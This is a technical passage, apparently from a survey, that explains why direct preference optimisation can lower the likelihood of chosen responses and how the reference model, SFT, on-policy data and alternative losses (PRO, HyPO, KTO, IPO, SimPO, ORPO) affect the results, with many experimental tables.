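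A finite target does not stop the chosen response's probability from falling, because the distillation loss for one pair still depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. Log-probabilities of −60 and −80 would satisfy the target of 1.5. Fisch and colleagues show that distillation matches the usual reinforcement learning objective if the pairs are diverse enough, because comparisons with many other responses then constrain each one.

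Identity preference optimisation also has a finite target, but when Razin and colleagues used it to train OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01.

### Likelihood underdetermination

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) traces the problem to the loss function. If the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both move by the same amount, the loss does not change, so it cannot determine how likely either response should be. The paper calls this likelihood underdetermination. The three rows of the opening table are an example.

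They also suggest why the drift tends to be downwards. A trained language model gives sensible responses far more probability than meaningless text, and training on new material tends to disturb this. Once the gap between the two responses is wide enough, DPO has almost no gradient left to restore the probability they have lost.

Their repair starts by splitting the loss in two. Write $\Delta = \hat r_w - \hat r_l$ for the gap between the implicit rewards. For a single pair, the DPO loss is exactly

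$$-\log \sigma(\Delta) = \log 2 - \frac{\Delta}{2} + \mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12 \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

where the last term is the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$. The middle term rewards a wider gap. The last term is a regulariser that holds the gap back. With $\Delta = 2.5$, the sum is $0.693 - 1.25 + 0.636 = 0.079$, as before.

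The regulariser does not depend on which response people preferred, so it can apply to any two responses, including unlabelled ones. It would be zero for every possible pair only if the model still matched the reference exactly. Ordinary DPO applies it only to the labelled pair, so the probabilities of both responses can still rise or fall together.

Comparing every possible pair of responses would take too much computation, so Guo and colleagues treat all the unlabelled responses as a single "hyper response". Its probability is easy to compute because it is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. They call the resulting method proximalized preference optimization (PRO).

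In the opening example, the hyper response has a probability of almost exactly 1 before and after training, so its implicit reward stays at about zero, which makes it a fixed reference for the other two responses. The next table adds the regulariser's values for these two comparisons, weighted equally.

| Implicit rewards, chosen and rejected | DPO loss | Added terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and −0.5 | 0.079 | 0.46 |
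| 0 and −2.5 | 0.079 | 0.64 |
| −2.0 and −4.5 | 0.079 | 2.00 |

The worst outcome is now clearly the one where both responses collapse. For a gap of 2.5, the added terms are smallest when the chosen response's reward rises by 1.25 and the rejected one's falls by 1.25.

Guo and colleagues prove a more general result. If a best solution exists, it multiplies the reference model's probabilities for all unlabelled responses by the same factor, those for preferred responses by a larger factor, and those for dispreferred responses by a smaller one. With a single pair, the chosen response must become more likely, because it has the largest factor and the factors average 1 under the reference model. A best solution exists only if the developer sets the regulariser's strength appropriately.

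In their experiments, PRO reduced the fall in likelihood and performed about as well as DPO or better. It also works with single responses marked good or bad. When bad examples outnumbered good ones by 100 to 1, it did about as well as with balanced data. Guo and colleagues object that adding a likelihood term to DPO may work against the purpose of preference training. PRO avoids this because its extra terms don't train the model to imitate the chosen response.

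### Are pretrained models more vulnerable?

Unbounded rewards and underdetermination come from the loss, so they apply to any starting model. Displacement and squeezing also depend on the model's probabilities. Three direct comparisons mostly found that these two problems affect pretrained models less, even though pretrained models often give both responses in a pair a low probability and squeezing is worse when the rejected response is unlikely.

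Razin and colleagues repeated the one-word experiment on pretrained models without the initial SFT. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability in each case.

| Model | Chosen and rejected word | With SFT first | Without SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.21 | 0.10 |
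| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.59 | 0.99 |

The fall was smaller without SFT in four cases and larger in two. Words with a clearly different meaning gained probability in two cases without SFT and in three with it. These six cases, all with one-word answers, are too limited to settle whether pretrained models are generally worse off, but they don't suggest it.

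*From r to Q* (2024) compared DPO with and without prior SFT on full responses, using Pythia-2.8B and summaries of Reddit posts. With SFT first, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell during DPO. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the reward of the chosen responses stayed above zero, which means they were more likely than before DPO.

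The explanation in *From r to Q* is that SFT on the chosen responses almost guarantees a later fall. For responses sampled from the reference model, the average implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

which is negative as soon as the two models differ. In the earlier toy case with two responses, training with $\beta = 1$ changed their implicit rewards from 0 to −0.295 and 0.705. Weighted by the reference probabilities of 80% and 20%, these average about −0.095, although training had improved the model. SFT on the chosen responses makes the reference resemble whoever wrote them, so the chosen responses behave like samples from it and should lose probability on average. The argument is only as exact as that resemblance,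 and a pretrained model has much less of it.

Ren and Sutherland compared DPO after zero, one and ten passes of SFT, with the same learning rate throughout. The more SFT the model had received, the faster the probabilities fell during DPO. They attribute this to long SFT concentrating the model's distribution, which strengthens the squeeze. This effect seems to have outweighed the benefit of SFT making the responses more likely beforehand.

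All three comparisons measure how far the probabilities fall, which is a poor guide to the resulting model's quality. After SFT, a model has more probability to lose, but what it loses may go to other reasonable answers. In a pretrained model, the most likely text may be a continuation of the prompt that doesn't answer it, so squeezing even a little probability toward that text could do more harm. This is an inference from how squeezing works, and none of the three comparisons tests it on ordinary prompts.

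The same inference may explain why Mistral-7b's toxicity score collapsed in 2024. DPO may have moved probability away from both responses in the training pairs and towards toxic continuations that the pretrained model already favoured. This could have happened even if the model rated responses accurately, the labels were correct and the loss fell as intended. Testing this explanation would require recording the probabilities of the chosen responses during training and sampling what the model generates instead, for both Mistral-7b and its instruction-tuned version.

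## Why does DPO depend on the starting model and on who wrote the responses?

DPO uses the starting model both as the starting point for training and, in a frozen copy, as the reference model that limits how far training should move. A model that rarely writes good answers is at a disadvantage in both roles. The source of the responses also matters because DPO's loss depends only on the probabilities of the responses in the preference pairs. If those responses differ greatly from what the model itself writes, the model's own writing can get worse without affecting the loss.

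### How the reference limits the result

In DPO's derivation, the formula for the best policy depends only on the reference model and the reward, so in principle the model that training starts from doesn't matter. The table uses the earlier example of a prompt with two possible responses, whose rewards are 0 and 1, and shows how often the best policy gives the better one.

| Better response under the reference | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.1 |
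|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 99.995% |
| 20% | 40.5% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| One in a million | 0.0003% | 2.2% |

A small $\beta$ can make up for a fairly low starting probability, but not for an extremely low one. A pretrained model may give an extremely low probability to some kinds of good answer, such as a worked solution in a set format.

The starting point also matters in practice, because training takes a limited number of small steps. The same model usually fills both roles, so they are hard to separate.

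### How strongly the reference should hold the model back

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) varied $\beta$ while training two seven-billion-parameter models with DPO on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The models were Mistral-7B after SFT on UltraChat, and Tulu-2-7B, which is Llama 2 7B after SFT on a mixture of instruction data. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores and the accuracy of likelihood ranking on UltraFeedback validation pairs.

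| β | Mistral-7B, score | Tulu-2-7B, score | Mistral-7B, ranking accuracy | Tulu-2-7B, ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate | 70.4% | 68.0% |

Both models did best with a $\beta$ well below the 0.1 that earlier projects had used with them. But the useful range is narrow. Tulu-2-7B did best at 0.02, fell below its original score at 0.01, and broke down at 0.005. A smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B after SFT, also did best at 0.02.

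Ranking accuracy rose steadily as $\beta$ fell and was highest at the setting that ruined Tulu-2-7B. A lower $\beta$ constrains the model less, which lets DPO reverse more of the reference model's wrong orderings but also lets the model change in other ways.

Liu and colleagues found that these other changes affected a small set of tokens very strongly. A token whose log-probability falls by 10 becomes about 22,000 times less likely, yet with $\beta = 0.01$ this lowers the response's implicit reward by only 0.1. The penalty applies to the total for the response, so it does little to prevent an extreme change in one token. The end-of-response token lost the most probability, so the models wrote longer answers.

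The benefit of DPO also varied widely between similar models in the experiment. At its best setting, DPO added 8.7 points to Mistral-7B's score but only 2.0 to Tulu-2-7B's. Both models were the same size, had already gone through SFT and were trained on the same pairs, but they differed in their pretraining and in their SFT data.

### Training without a reference, or with a stronger one

The reference may limit the result, but removing it lowered the score when Liu and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B. They used $\beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ as the reward, which still encourages varied output but no longer holds the model near its starting point. At its best setting, this version scored 12.84, against 16.25 for DPO, and its answers were about twice as long. They also tried using the probability of the response without the prompt as the reference, which scored 13.63.

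ORPO, a preference method that replaces the reference with an SFT term, scored 14.7 in a comparable setting, higher than DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ but lower than DPO at $\beta = 0.01$. Which method scores higher in a comparison can therefore depend on whether DPO had a suitable $\beta$.

Liu and colleagues then used a stronger model as the reference. On the same benchmark, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 scores 20.55 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scores 34.40. The table gives the best result for each combination over several values of $\beta$.

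| Reference model | Training Mistral-7B | Training Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Mistral-7B gained most from a reference that was instruction-tuned from the same pretrained model, although this was not the strongest reference. Tulu-2-7B gained slightly from another member of the Llama family. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference has to be compatible with the model being trained, perhaps through similar design or pretraining text. The evidence for this is limited because they tested only two starting models and two stronger references.

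Using a different model as the reference also means the implicit reward no longer starts at zero. Suppose the starting model gives the chosen and rejected responses log-probabilities of −60 and −62, while the stronger reference gives them −45 and −55. The log-ratios are −15 and −7, so the implicit reward initially favours the rejected response. The loss falls to its usual starting value of 0.693 only when the model prefers the chosen response by 10 nats, as the reference does.

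Training with a strong reference can therefore teach the model that reference's preferences as well as those in the labels. This may be why the best $\beta$ rose to 1.0 with a suitable stronger reference, since a larger $\beta$ keeps the target closer to the reference. Even with $\beta = 10$, Mistral-7B reached 18.74 with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as its reference.

In principle, DPO could also train a pretrained model against an instruction-tuned reference, which would separate the starting model's two roles. Liu and colleagues' experiments don't show whether this would work, because all their starting models had already had SFT.

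### Why an offline loss can miss a change in the model's writing

DPO is an offline method, meaning it learns from a fixed set of responses, so changing the reference model does not change which responses the loss covers. An online method such as PPO has the model write new responses during training and applies the KL penalty to those.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse this difference through coverage, which measures how well the distribution that supplied the data covers what a trained model might write. Their main results assume that the reference model wrote the responses in the data. Global coverage then requires that no policy $\pi$ that training could produce makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference does:

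$$\max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail completely without global coverage, even if its implicit reward is nearly correct on the responses the reference model generates. Their proof uses a reference model that generates only two of three possible responses.

For example, suppose the reference gives those two responses 50% each, their true rewards differ by 0.5, and $\beta = 0.1$. The best policy gives them 99.3% and 0.7%. If the learned implicit reward is too low by 0.05 for both responses, the difference between them is still 0.5, so the DPO loss is the same, but both probabilities are multiplied by $e^{-0.05/0.1}$, or about 0.61.

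| Response | Reference | Best policy | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 50% | 99.3% | 60.2% |
| Worse | 50% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Absent from the data | 0% | 0% | 39.3% |

The model now gives an unseen response 39% of the time, and the data contain no information about how bad that response is. The KL divergence from the reference is infinite, because the reference assigns the response zero probability. A real language model gives every response some probability, which makes the divergence finite, but the penalty can still be large. If the reference gave the unseen response a probability of $10^{-30}$, the KL penalty on the learned policy would be about 2.7, more than five times the difference in reward that training was meant to exploit.

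*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a more extreme example of the same problem, in which a policy that minimises the DPO loss puts 90% of its probability on a response that the reference model never produces. PPO's penalty would rule out such a policy. Song and colleagues' example is harder to dismiss as artificial, because it does not need preferences that hold 100% of the time or large errors in the learned reward.

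A short argument shows how online training prevents this. The best policy has to do at least as well on the full objective as simply staying at the reference, where the penalty is zero. If every reward lies between $-R$ and $R$, moving away from the reference can gain at most $2R$, so the penalty cannot exceed that amount:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit on KL divergence is 20 nats. RLHF therefore needs good coverage only for policies within this distance of the reference, while DPO needs it for all policies. For both methods, the theorems bound the performance loss by a coverage constant times the root-mean-square error in the reward. RLHF's constant is never larger than DPO's, but it can still be very large, because a policy within the KL limit can make a rare response much more likely.

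The 2024 comparison of pretrained and instruction-tuned models was further from these conditions. The pretrained models had not written the responses in the preference datasets, and the response pairs may have contained little of the rambling or toxic text that such models produce on their own. If so, DPO could lower its loss on the pairs while barely constraining that text.

### Adding the model's own samples

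Song and colleagues tested their explanation with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which keeps DPO's loss on the labelled pairs. At each step, the model also writes some responses, which HyPO uses to estimate and reduce the model's KL divergence from the reference. These responses don't need labels or a reward model, but writing them takes extra computation.

The experiments used Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with SFT on human-written summaries before preference training. The table shows results judged by GPT-4 and averaged over three random seeds.

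| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO kept both models closer to the reference than DPO did and produced better summaries. The improvement is clearer for the larger model, because the smaller model's win rate varied by about 2.5 points between seeds. PPO had a higher win rate than HyPO, so keeping the model close to the reference may not explain all the benefit of online training.

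On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the MT-Bench conversation score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO also gained more than DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Both methods trained only the last four layers of this model, which may have limited how much DPO could degrade it.

### When moving towards unseen responses helps

A shift towards responses outside the data can also be an improvement. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that describes three responses by two features each: (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The reference model gives each response a probability of one third.

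If the only preference pair favours the second response over the third, DPO moves the model's weights in the direction of the difference between their features, (½, −½). The first response's features match this direction best. After enough training to separate the second and third responses by 2 nats, the probabilities are as follows.

| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First, absent from the data | 33.3% | 86.7% |
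| Second, chosen | 33.3% | 11.7% |
| Third, rejected | 33.3% | 1.6% |

The chosen response loses probability, which is called likelihood displacement. If people value the first feature and dislike the second, this displacement improves the model, because the unseen response is the best of the three. But the same update makes the model worse if the unseen response has some other fault that the two features don't capture.

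The outcome therefore depends on whether the model's internal features generalize the preference correctly to unseen responses. Instruction tuning could improve those features, or it could just make the unseen responses that gain probability more likely to be reasonable answers. Song and colleagues' example does not distinguish between these possibilities.

### Should the model write its own preference data?

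On-policy data consists of responses written by the model being trained, while off-policy data comes from other models, from people, or from a much earlier version of the model. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested when on-policy data helps.

Their most controlled tests on language models defined quality by response length, so they could compute the true reward exactly. In one task, the best responses were as short as possible, which the reference model rarely wrote. In another, the best responses were close to the average length, which it often wrote. The third task also rewarded short responses, but the researchers truncated 95% of the responses in the preference data, so the data no longer resembled what the reference model wrote.

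| Best responses | Preference data | Benefit of more recent samples | DPO or SFT on chosen responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare under the reference | Like the reference's writing | Clear | DPO better |
| Common under the reference | Like the reference's writing | Little | About equal |
| Rare under the reference | Unlike the reference's writing | Largest | DPO better |

A reward model trained on the original preference pairs scored the new responses, so the benefit of recent samples did not come from extra human judgements. Sampling let the researchers apply the same preferences to text that the model being trained was currently writing.

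Tajwar and colleagues also found that an on-policy version of DPO did better than ordinary DPO and on-policy reinforcement learning in the length tasks where the best responses were rare. New samples keep the comparisons relevant to the current model, and training against rejected responses shifts probability quickly. On-policy updates again led to higher rewards when they tested Pythia-1.4B with preferences over responses to ordinary instructions.

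These results seem to conflict with the 2024 pattern, because good answers are rare in a pretrained model too, so DPO should have had an advantage over SFT. The difference may be that a model that can follow instructions only has to shift towards its shorter answers, while a pretrained model may have to learn a form of answer that it hardly ever produces, and making a poor response less likely does not show it what to write instead.

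Of the experiments described earlier, the one clear success of DPO on a pretrained model used on-policy pairs to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on school mathematics. That model could already solve two thirds of the problems, whereas a pretrained model that never writes a good answer cannot supply one for the chosen side of a pair. The experiment therefore doesn't show that on-policy data would have made DPO work on Mistral-7b in 2024.

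On-policy pairs can also be too similar, as in the earlier safety experiment, where most pairs contained two refusals and DPO made the models refuse less often. Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO lowered the probability of the chosen responses for Pythia-1.4B, which trained on pairs from a single model, but raised it for Mistral-7B, which trained on UltraFeedback pairs from different models. They attribute the rise to more distinct responses and a model with enough capacity. Their comparison changed both at once, so it does not show how much each contributed.

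*THaLLE* (2024), a report on training models for financial analysis exams, paired each exam's correct explanation with a wrong one that the model had written. Mixing sources in this way is risky because DPO could separate the pair partly by recognising the model's own style. DPO improved both Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct by between 0.4 and 2.5 percentage points on three mock exams. The average gain was slightly larger for Qwen, although the report describes DPO as effective on Llama but of limited use on Qwen.

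### What SFT before DPO can repair

SFT on the chosen responses brings the model's writing closer to the preference data. The DPO pairs then contain the kind of text the model is likely to write, so the loss constrains more of its behaviour. The SFT model also becomes the reference, and it gives good answers a higher probability than the original model did, so the penalty discourages them less.

Tajwar and colleagues found that SFT on the chosen responses also raised the probability of the rejected responses. This makes sense because both are usually answers to the same prompt in a similar form. SFT therefore teaches the model the general style of the dataset, and DPO can then teach it which answers are better. This fits Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that a small amount of SFT was enough to fix the cold start problem.

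SFT does not stop a model from drifting away from the reference during DPO. Song and colleagues first trained the Pythia models on human summaries with SFT, but DPO still moved the smaller model 45 nats from the reference and the larger one 69 nats. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the larger model moved by an average of at least 1.3 nats per token.

SFT on the chosen responses also does little to fix the model's ranking of preference pairs, so DPO still has to correct the same errors. It can lower the model's quality if the chosen responses are worse than those the model already writes.

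A short SFT stage cannot supply much missing knowledge either, so a model that cannot do the mathematics will produce well-presented errors.

### Pairs that are too difficult

Some preference pairs may be too difficult for a particular model to learn from. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) measured the difficulty of each example by its validation loss. In experiments with four SFT models on UltraFeedback, training on overly difficult examples lowered the win rate by 9.4%.

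If the DPO loss on a validation pair is above 0.693, training on other pairs has moved the implicit reward in the wrong direction for that pair. The model may lack the capacity to represent the difference between the two responses, the label may be wrong, or people may have chosen for different reasons than they did in similar pairs. A high loss does not distinguish between these cases.

Dataset size also affects capacity. Tajwar and colleagues tested this in a simplified task with ten-token responses. With few prompts, training on pairs made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. With more prompts, the chosen responses also became less likely, while other responses became more likely. The model could still widen the gap within each pair, but it could no longer raise the probability of every chosen response separately.

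This suggests that a larger model should cope better with a given set of pairs, but in Song and colleagues' summarisation experiment, Pythia-2.8B drifted further from its reference than Pythia-1.4B did. Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B gained very different amounts from DPO although they were the same size. Parameter count is therefore a poor predictor of how DPO will affect a model.

### Learning from two weak responses

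Easier pairs can also teach a model something. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can improve by learning the difference between two responses, even if both are worse than what it already writes.

They first tested this on bold section headings, which are easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally averaged 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word becoming a heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and using pairs with equal numbers of headings left it close to the original, at 6.1.

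The result supports the hypothesis, but it also shows why DPO can push a preference too far. The pairs taught the model that more headings were better, but none included a response with too many. The model extrapolated beyond the data, as in Song and colleagues' three-response example, and here the result was plainly bad.

Their main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which is Llama 3.1 8B after SFT on instructions. They had two small instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models answer the same prompts, and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen. The last two columns show the average over 11 benchmarks and the score on AlpacaEval 2, which is one of the 11.

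| DPO data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average of 11 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 32.8 |

Training on the 3B and 1.5B pairs worked as well as training on the original Tülu 3 data, which used responses from much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge. The 3B model averaged 57.5, about the same as the starting model. The 1.5B model averaged 45.8, yet its responses were useful when paired with worse ones. More than a third of the gain from 57.2 to 63.4 came from AlpacaEval 2, but the average over the other ten benchmarks rose by more than 4 points.

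To see how much the contrast mattered, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the quality of the responses from 1 to 5. Results generally improved as the average quality difference between chosen and rejected responses grew, then levelled off at about 0.55. Raising the quality of the chosen responses helped until they were about as good as the starting model's own, but brought little gain beyond that.

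Larger differences in model size did not always produce better data. Pairing responses from the 72B model with responses from the 32B or 14B model made Tülu-3-8B-SFT worse. The probabilities of both responses fell during this training. Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO hurt the model by lowering the probability of answers much better than its own. The small difference in quality between those large models may also have contributed, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

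A simplified mathematical model shows how two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. Suppose that each model classifies points by which side of a plane through the origin they lie on, and that a unit vector $\theta^*$ describes the correct plane. The student learns to prefer the labels of a better teacher, $\theta_c$, to those of a worse one, $\theta_r$. If both vectors have length 1, the average update is proportional to $\theta_c - \theta_r$. Its component in the correct direction is

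$$\langle \theta_c - \theta_r,\; \theta^* \rangle = \alpha_c - \alpha_r$$

where $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely each teacher agrees with $\theta^*$. A teacher with 70% accuracy has $\alpha_c = 0.59$, and one with 60% accuracy has $\alpha_r = 0.31$, so the update has a component of 0.28 in the correct direction. A student with 80% accuracy can therefore learn from them. The part of the update that does not point towards $\theta^*$ could still make the student worse if it reinforced the student's own errors. In a space with many dimensions, random errors rarely line up in this way. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would help this student.

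The update in this model never shrinks, so too much training makes the student follow the teachers' errors. Assuming that these errors are random is also optimistic for language models, because models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes.

The recipe also worked on a second starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT. It raised the average score from 50.0 to 55.0, while that model's original preference data raised it to 54.8. The DPO training of Olmo 3, described earlier, came later in 2025 and also took its rejected responses from a much smaller model.

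All these pairs were off-policy, since other models wrote both responses. But the responses were ordinary answers to instructions, written by instruction-tuned models, and every model trained on them had already been through SFT. The results therefore don't show whether a pretrained model without SFT could learn from the same contrast. A direct test would train Llama 3.1 8B on the 3B and 1.5B pairs before any SFT and compare its gain with that of Tülu-3-8B-SFT.

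## Does the best preference method depend on the model?

DPO's trouble with some starting models comes partly from its loss and partly from its reference model, and other preference methods change one or both. If another method succeeds on a pretrained model where DPO fails, the model's poor ranking of answers cannot fully explain DPO's failure. KTO provides some evidence of this. Broader comparisons of methods are harder to interpret because a method's rank also depends on its settings, the training data and how researchers score the answers.

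### Four alternatives to DPO

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) changes the shape of the loss. IPO's loss is the squared distance from a fixed target, $1/(2\tau)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Like DPO, IPO constrains only the difference between the responses and keeps the reference model. A pretrained model that cannot yet answer questions should therefore have about as much trouble with IPO as with DPO.

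Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a method that learns from single responses rated good or bad, so it needs no pairs. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the two psychologists who studied how people value gains and losses. The loss for one response is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big(1 - \sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - \beta z_0)\big) & \text{if the response is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta z_0 - \hat r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if it is bad} \end{cases}$$

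Here $\hat r_\theta$ is the same implicit reward as in DPO, and the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are normally 1. The baseline $z_0$ estimates how far the model has moved from the reference overall. To estimate this with little compute, training matches each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. Each response has its own term, so the loss rises if a good response becomes less likely. KTO should therefore help keep good responses from becoming less likely when SFT has not already made them likely, although a pretrained reference still limits how far the model can move.

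SimPO (simple preference optimisation) has no reference model. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token and requires the chosen response to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

SimPO has no reference model, which removes the pull towards a pretrained model's old habits but also the protection against drifting into bad text. Before training, SimPO's score is already nonzero and ranks responses exactly as length-normalised likelihood does. That likelihood predicts preferences about equally poorly in pretrained and instruction-tuned models, so SimPO's starting point gives no reason to expect it to fail on pretrained models in particular.

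ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) also has no reference model, and it builds SFT into the loss. If $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the geometric means of the token probabilities in the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p_w - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log \frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

The first term of ORPO's loss is the SFT loss per token on the chosen response. Of the four methods, ORPO should suit a pretrained model best, because this term trains the model to answer.

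The next table applies all five losses to the earlier example, in which three very different outcomes have the same DPO loss. Each response has 40 tokens, and the settings are $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO and KTO, $\tau = 0.1$ for IPO (a target of 5 nats), $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ for SimPO, and $\lambda = 0.1$ for ORPO. The KTO figure is the sum of the losses for the two responses, with $z_0 = 0$.

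| Log-probability of chosen and rejected | DPO | IPO | KTO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 and −45 (before training) | 0.69 | 25 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| −20 and −50 | 0.08 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| −40 and −70 | 0.08 | 400 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.03 |
| −60 and −90 | 0.08 | 400 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 1.53 |

IPO and SimPO each give all three outcomes the same loss, although IPO would reduce the gap in each case because it exceeds IPO's target. KTO and ORPO distinguish between the outcomes, and both give the highest loss to the one in which both responses collapse. KTO's loss for that outcome is still lower than before training, while ORPO's is higher.

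### KTO and DPO without SFT

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO and DPO, with and without SFT, on four Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and three first-generation Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion. The smallest Llama appears as LLaMA-1 in *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs*. The preference data combined HH-RLHF, Stanford Human Preferences and OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the responses that SFT would have used as targets, judging both on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness.

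After SFT, KTO and DPO did about equally well at every size. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant for the 7- and 30-billion-parameter ones. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models. On the two larger Llama models, KTO without SFT did about as well as KTO after SFT. This wasn't true of any other method in the study.

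Without SFT, models trained with DPO rambled and made up whole conversations, and their answers became much longer. KTO left the average answer length roughly unchanged.

KTO worked on Llama models where DPO did not. This is the most direct evidence that pretrained models can be sensitive to the preference method. It also counts against the idea that they fail under DPO because they cannot represent the reward, since KTO uses the same implicit reward, computed from the same pretrained reference.

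Part of the reason may be how the two losses treat examples that the model gets badly wrong. If the rejected response's implicit reward is 4 higher than the chosen response's, DPO's weight on the pair is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. If a good response's reward is 4 below KTO's baseline, KTO's weight on it is only 0.018, compared with 0.25 at the start of training. Such examples therefore have almost no effect on training with KTO. That is useful if the label is wrong, but it could also stop the model from learning something difficult.

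Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this property on Zephyr's SFT model, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on chat conversations. After training on UltraFeedback with KTO, the model solved 53.5% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 40.0% after training with DPO. When they replaced KTO's curve with a logarithmic one like DPO's, so that badly wrong examples kept a large weight, the score fell to 42.5%. Most of KTO's advantage on this task therefore came from the shape of the curve. This model had already been through SFT, so the result may not explain why KTO prevented rambling in models without SFT.

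The comparison without SFT has two weaknesses. All methods used DPO's usual learning rate, although Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO works best with a rate 2 to 10 times higher. This probably held KTO back, but DPO's usual rate is meant for models that have had SFT, so DPO might also ramble less at a different rate. GPT-4 was also told to value conciseness, so a model that never stops writing would lose even if the first part of its answer was good.

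A newer model gives similar results for KTO. The pretrained Llama-3 8B scored 11.3 on length-corrected AlpacaEval after KTO alone and 10.6 after SFT and KTO. Its scores on the BBH reasoning tasks were nearly identical, and its GSM8K score was slightly lower without SFT (57.9 against 60.2). The two runs used different values of $\beta$, so small differences mean little.

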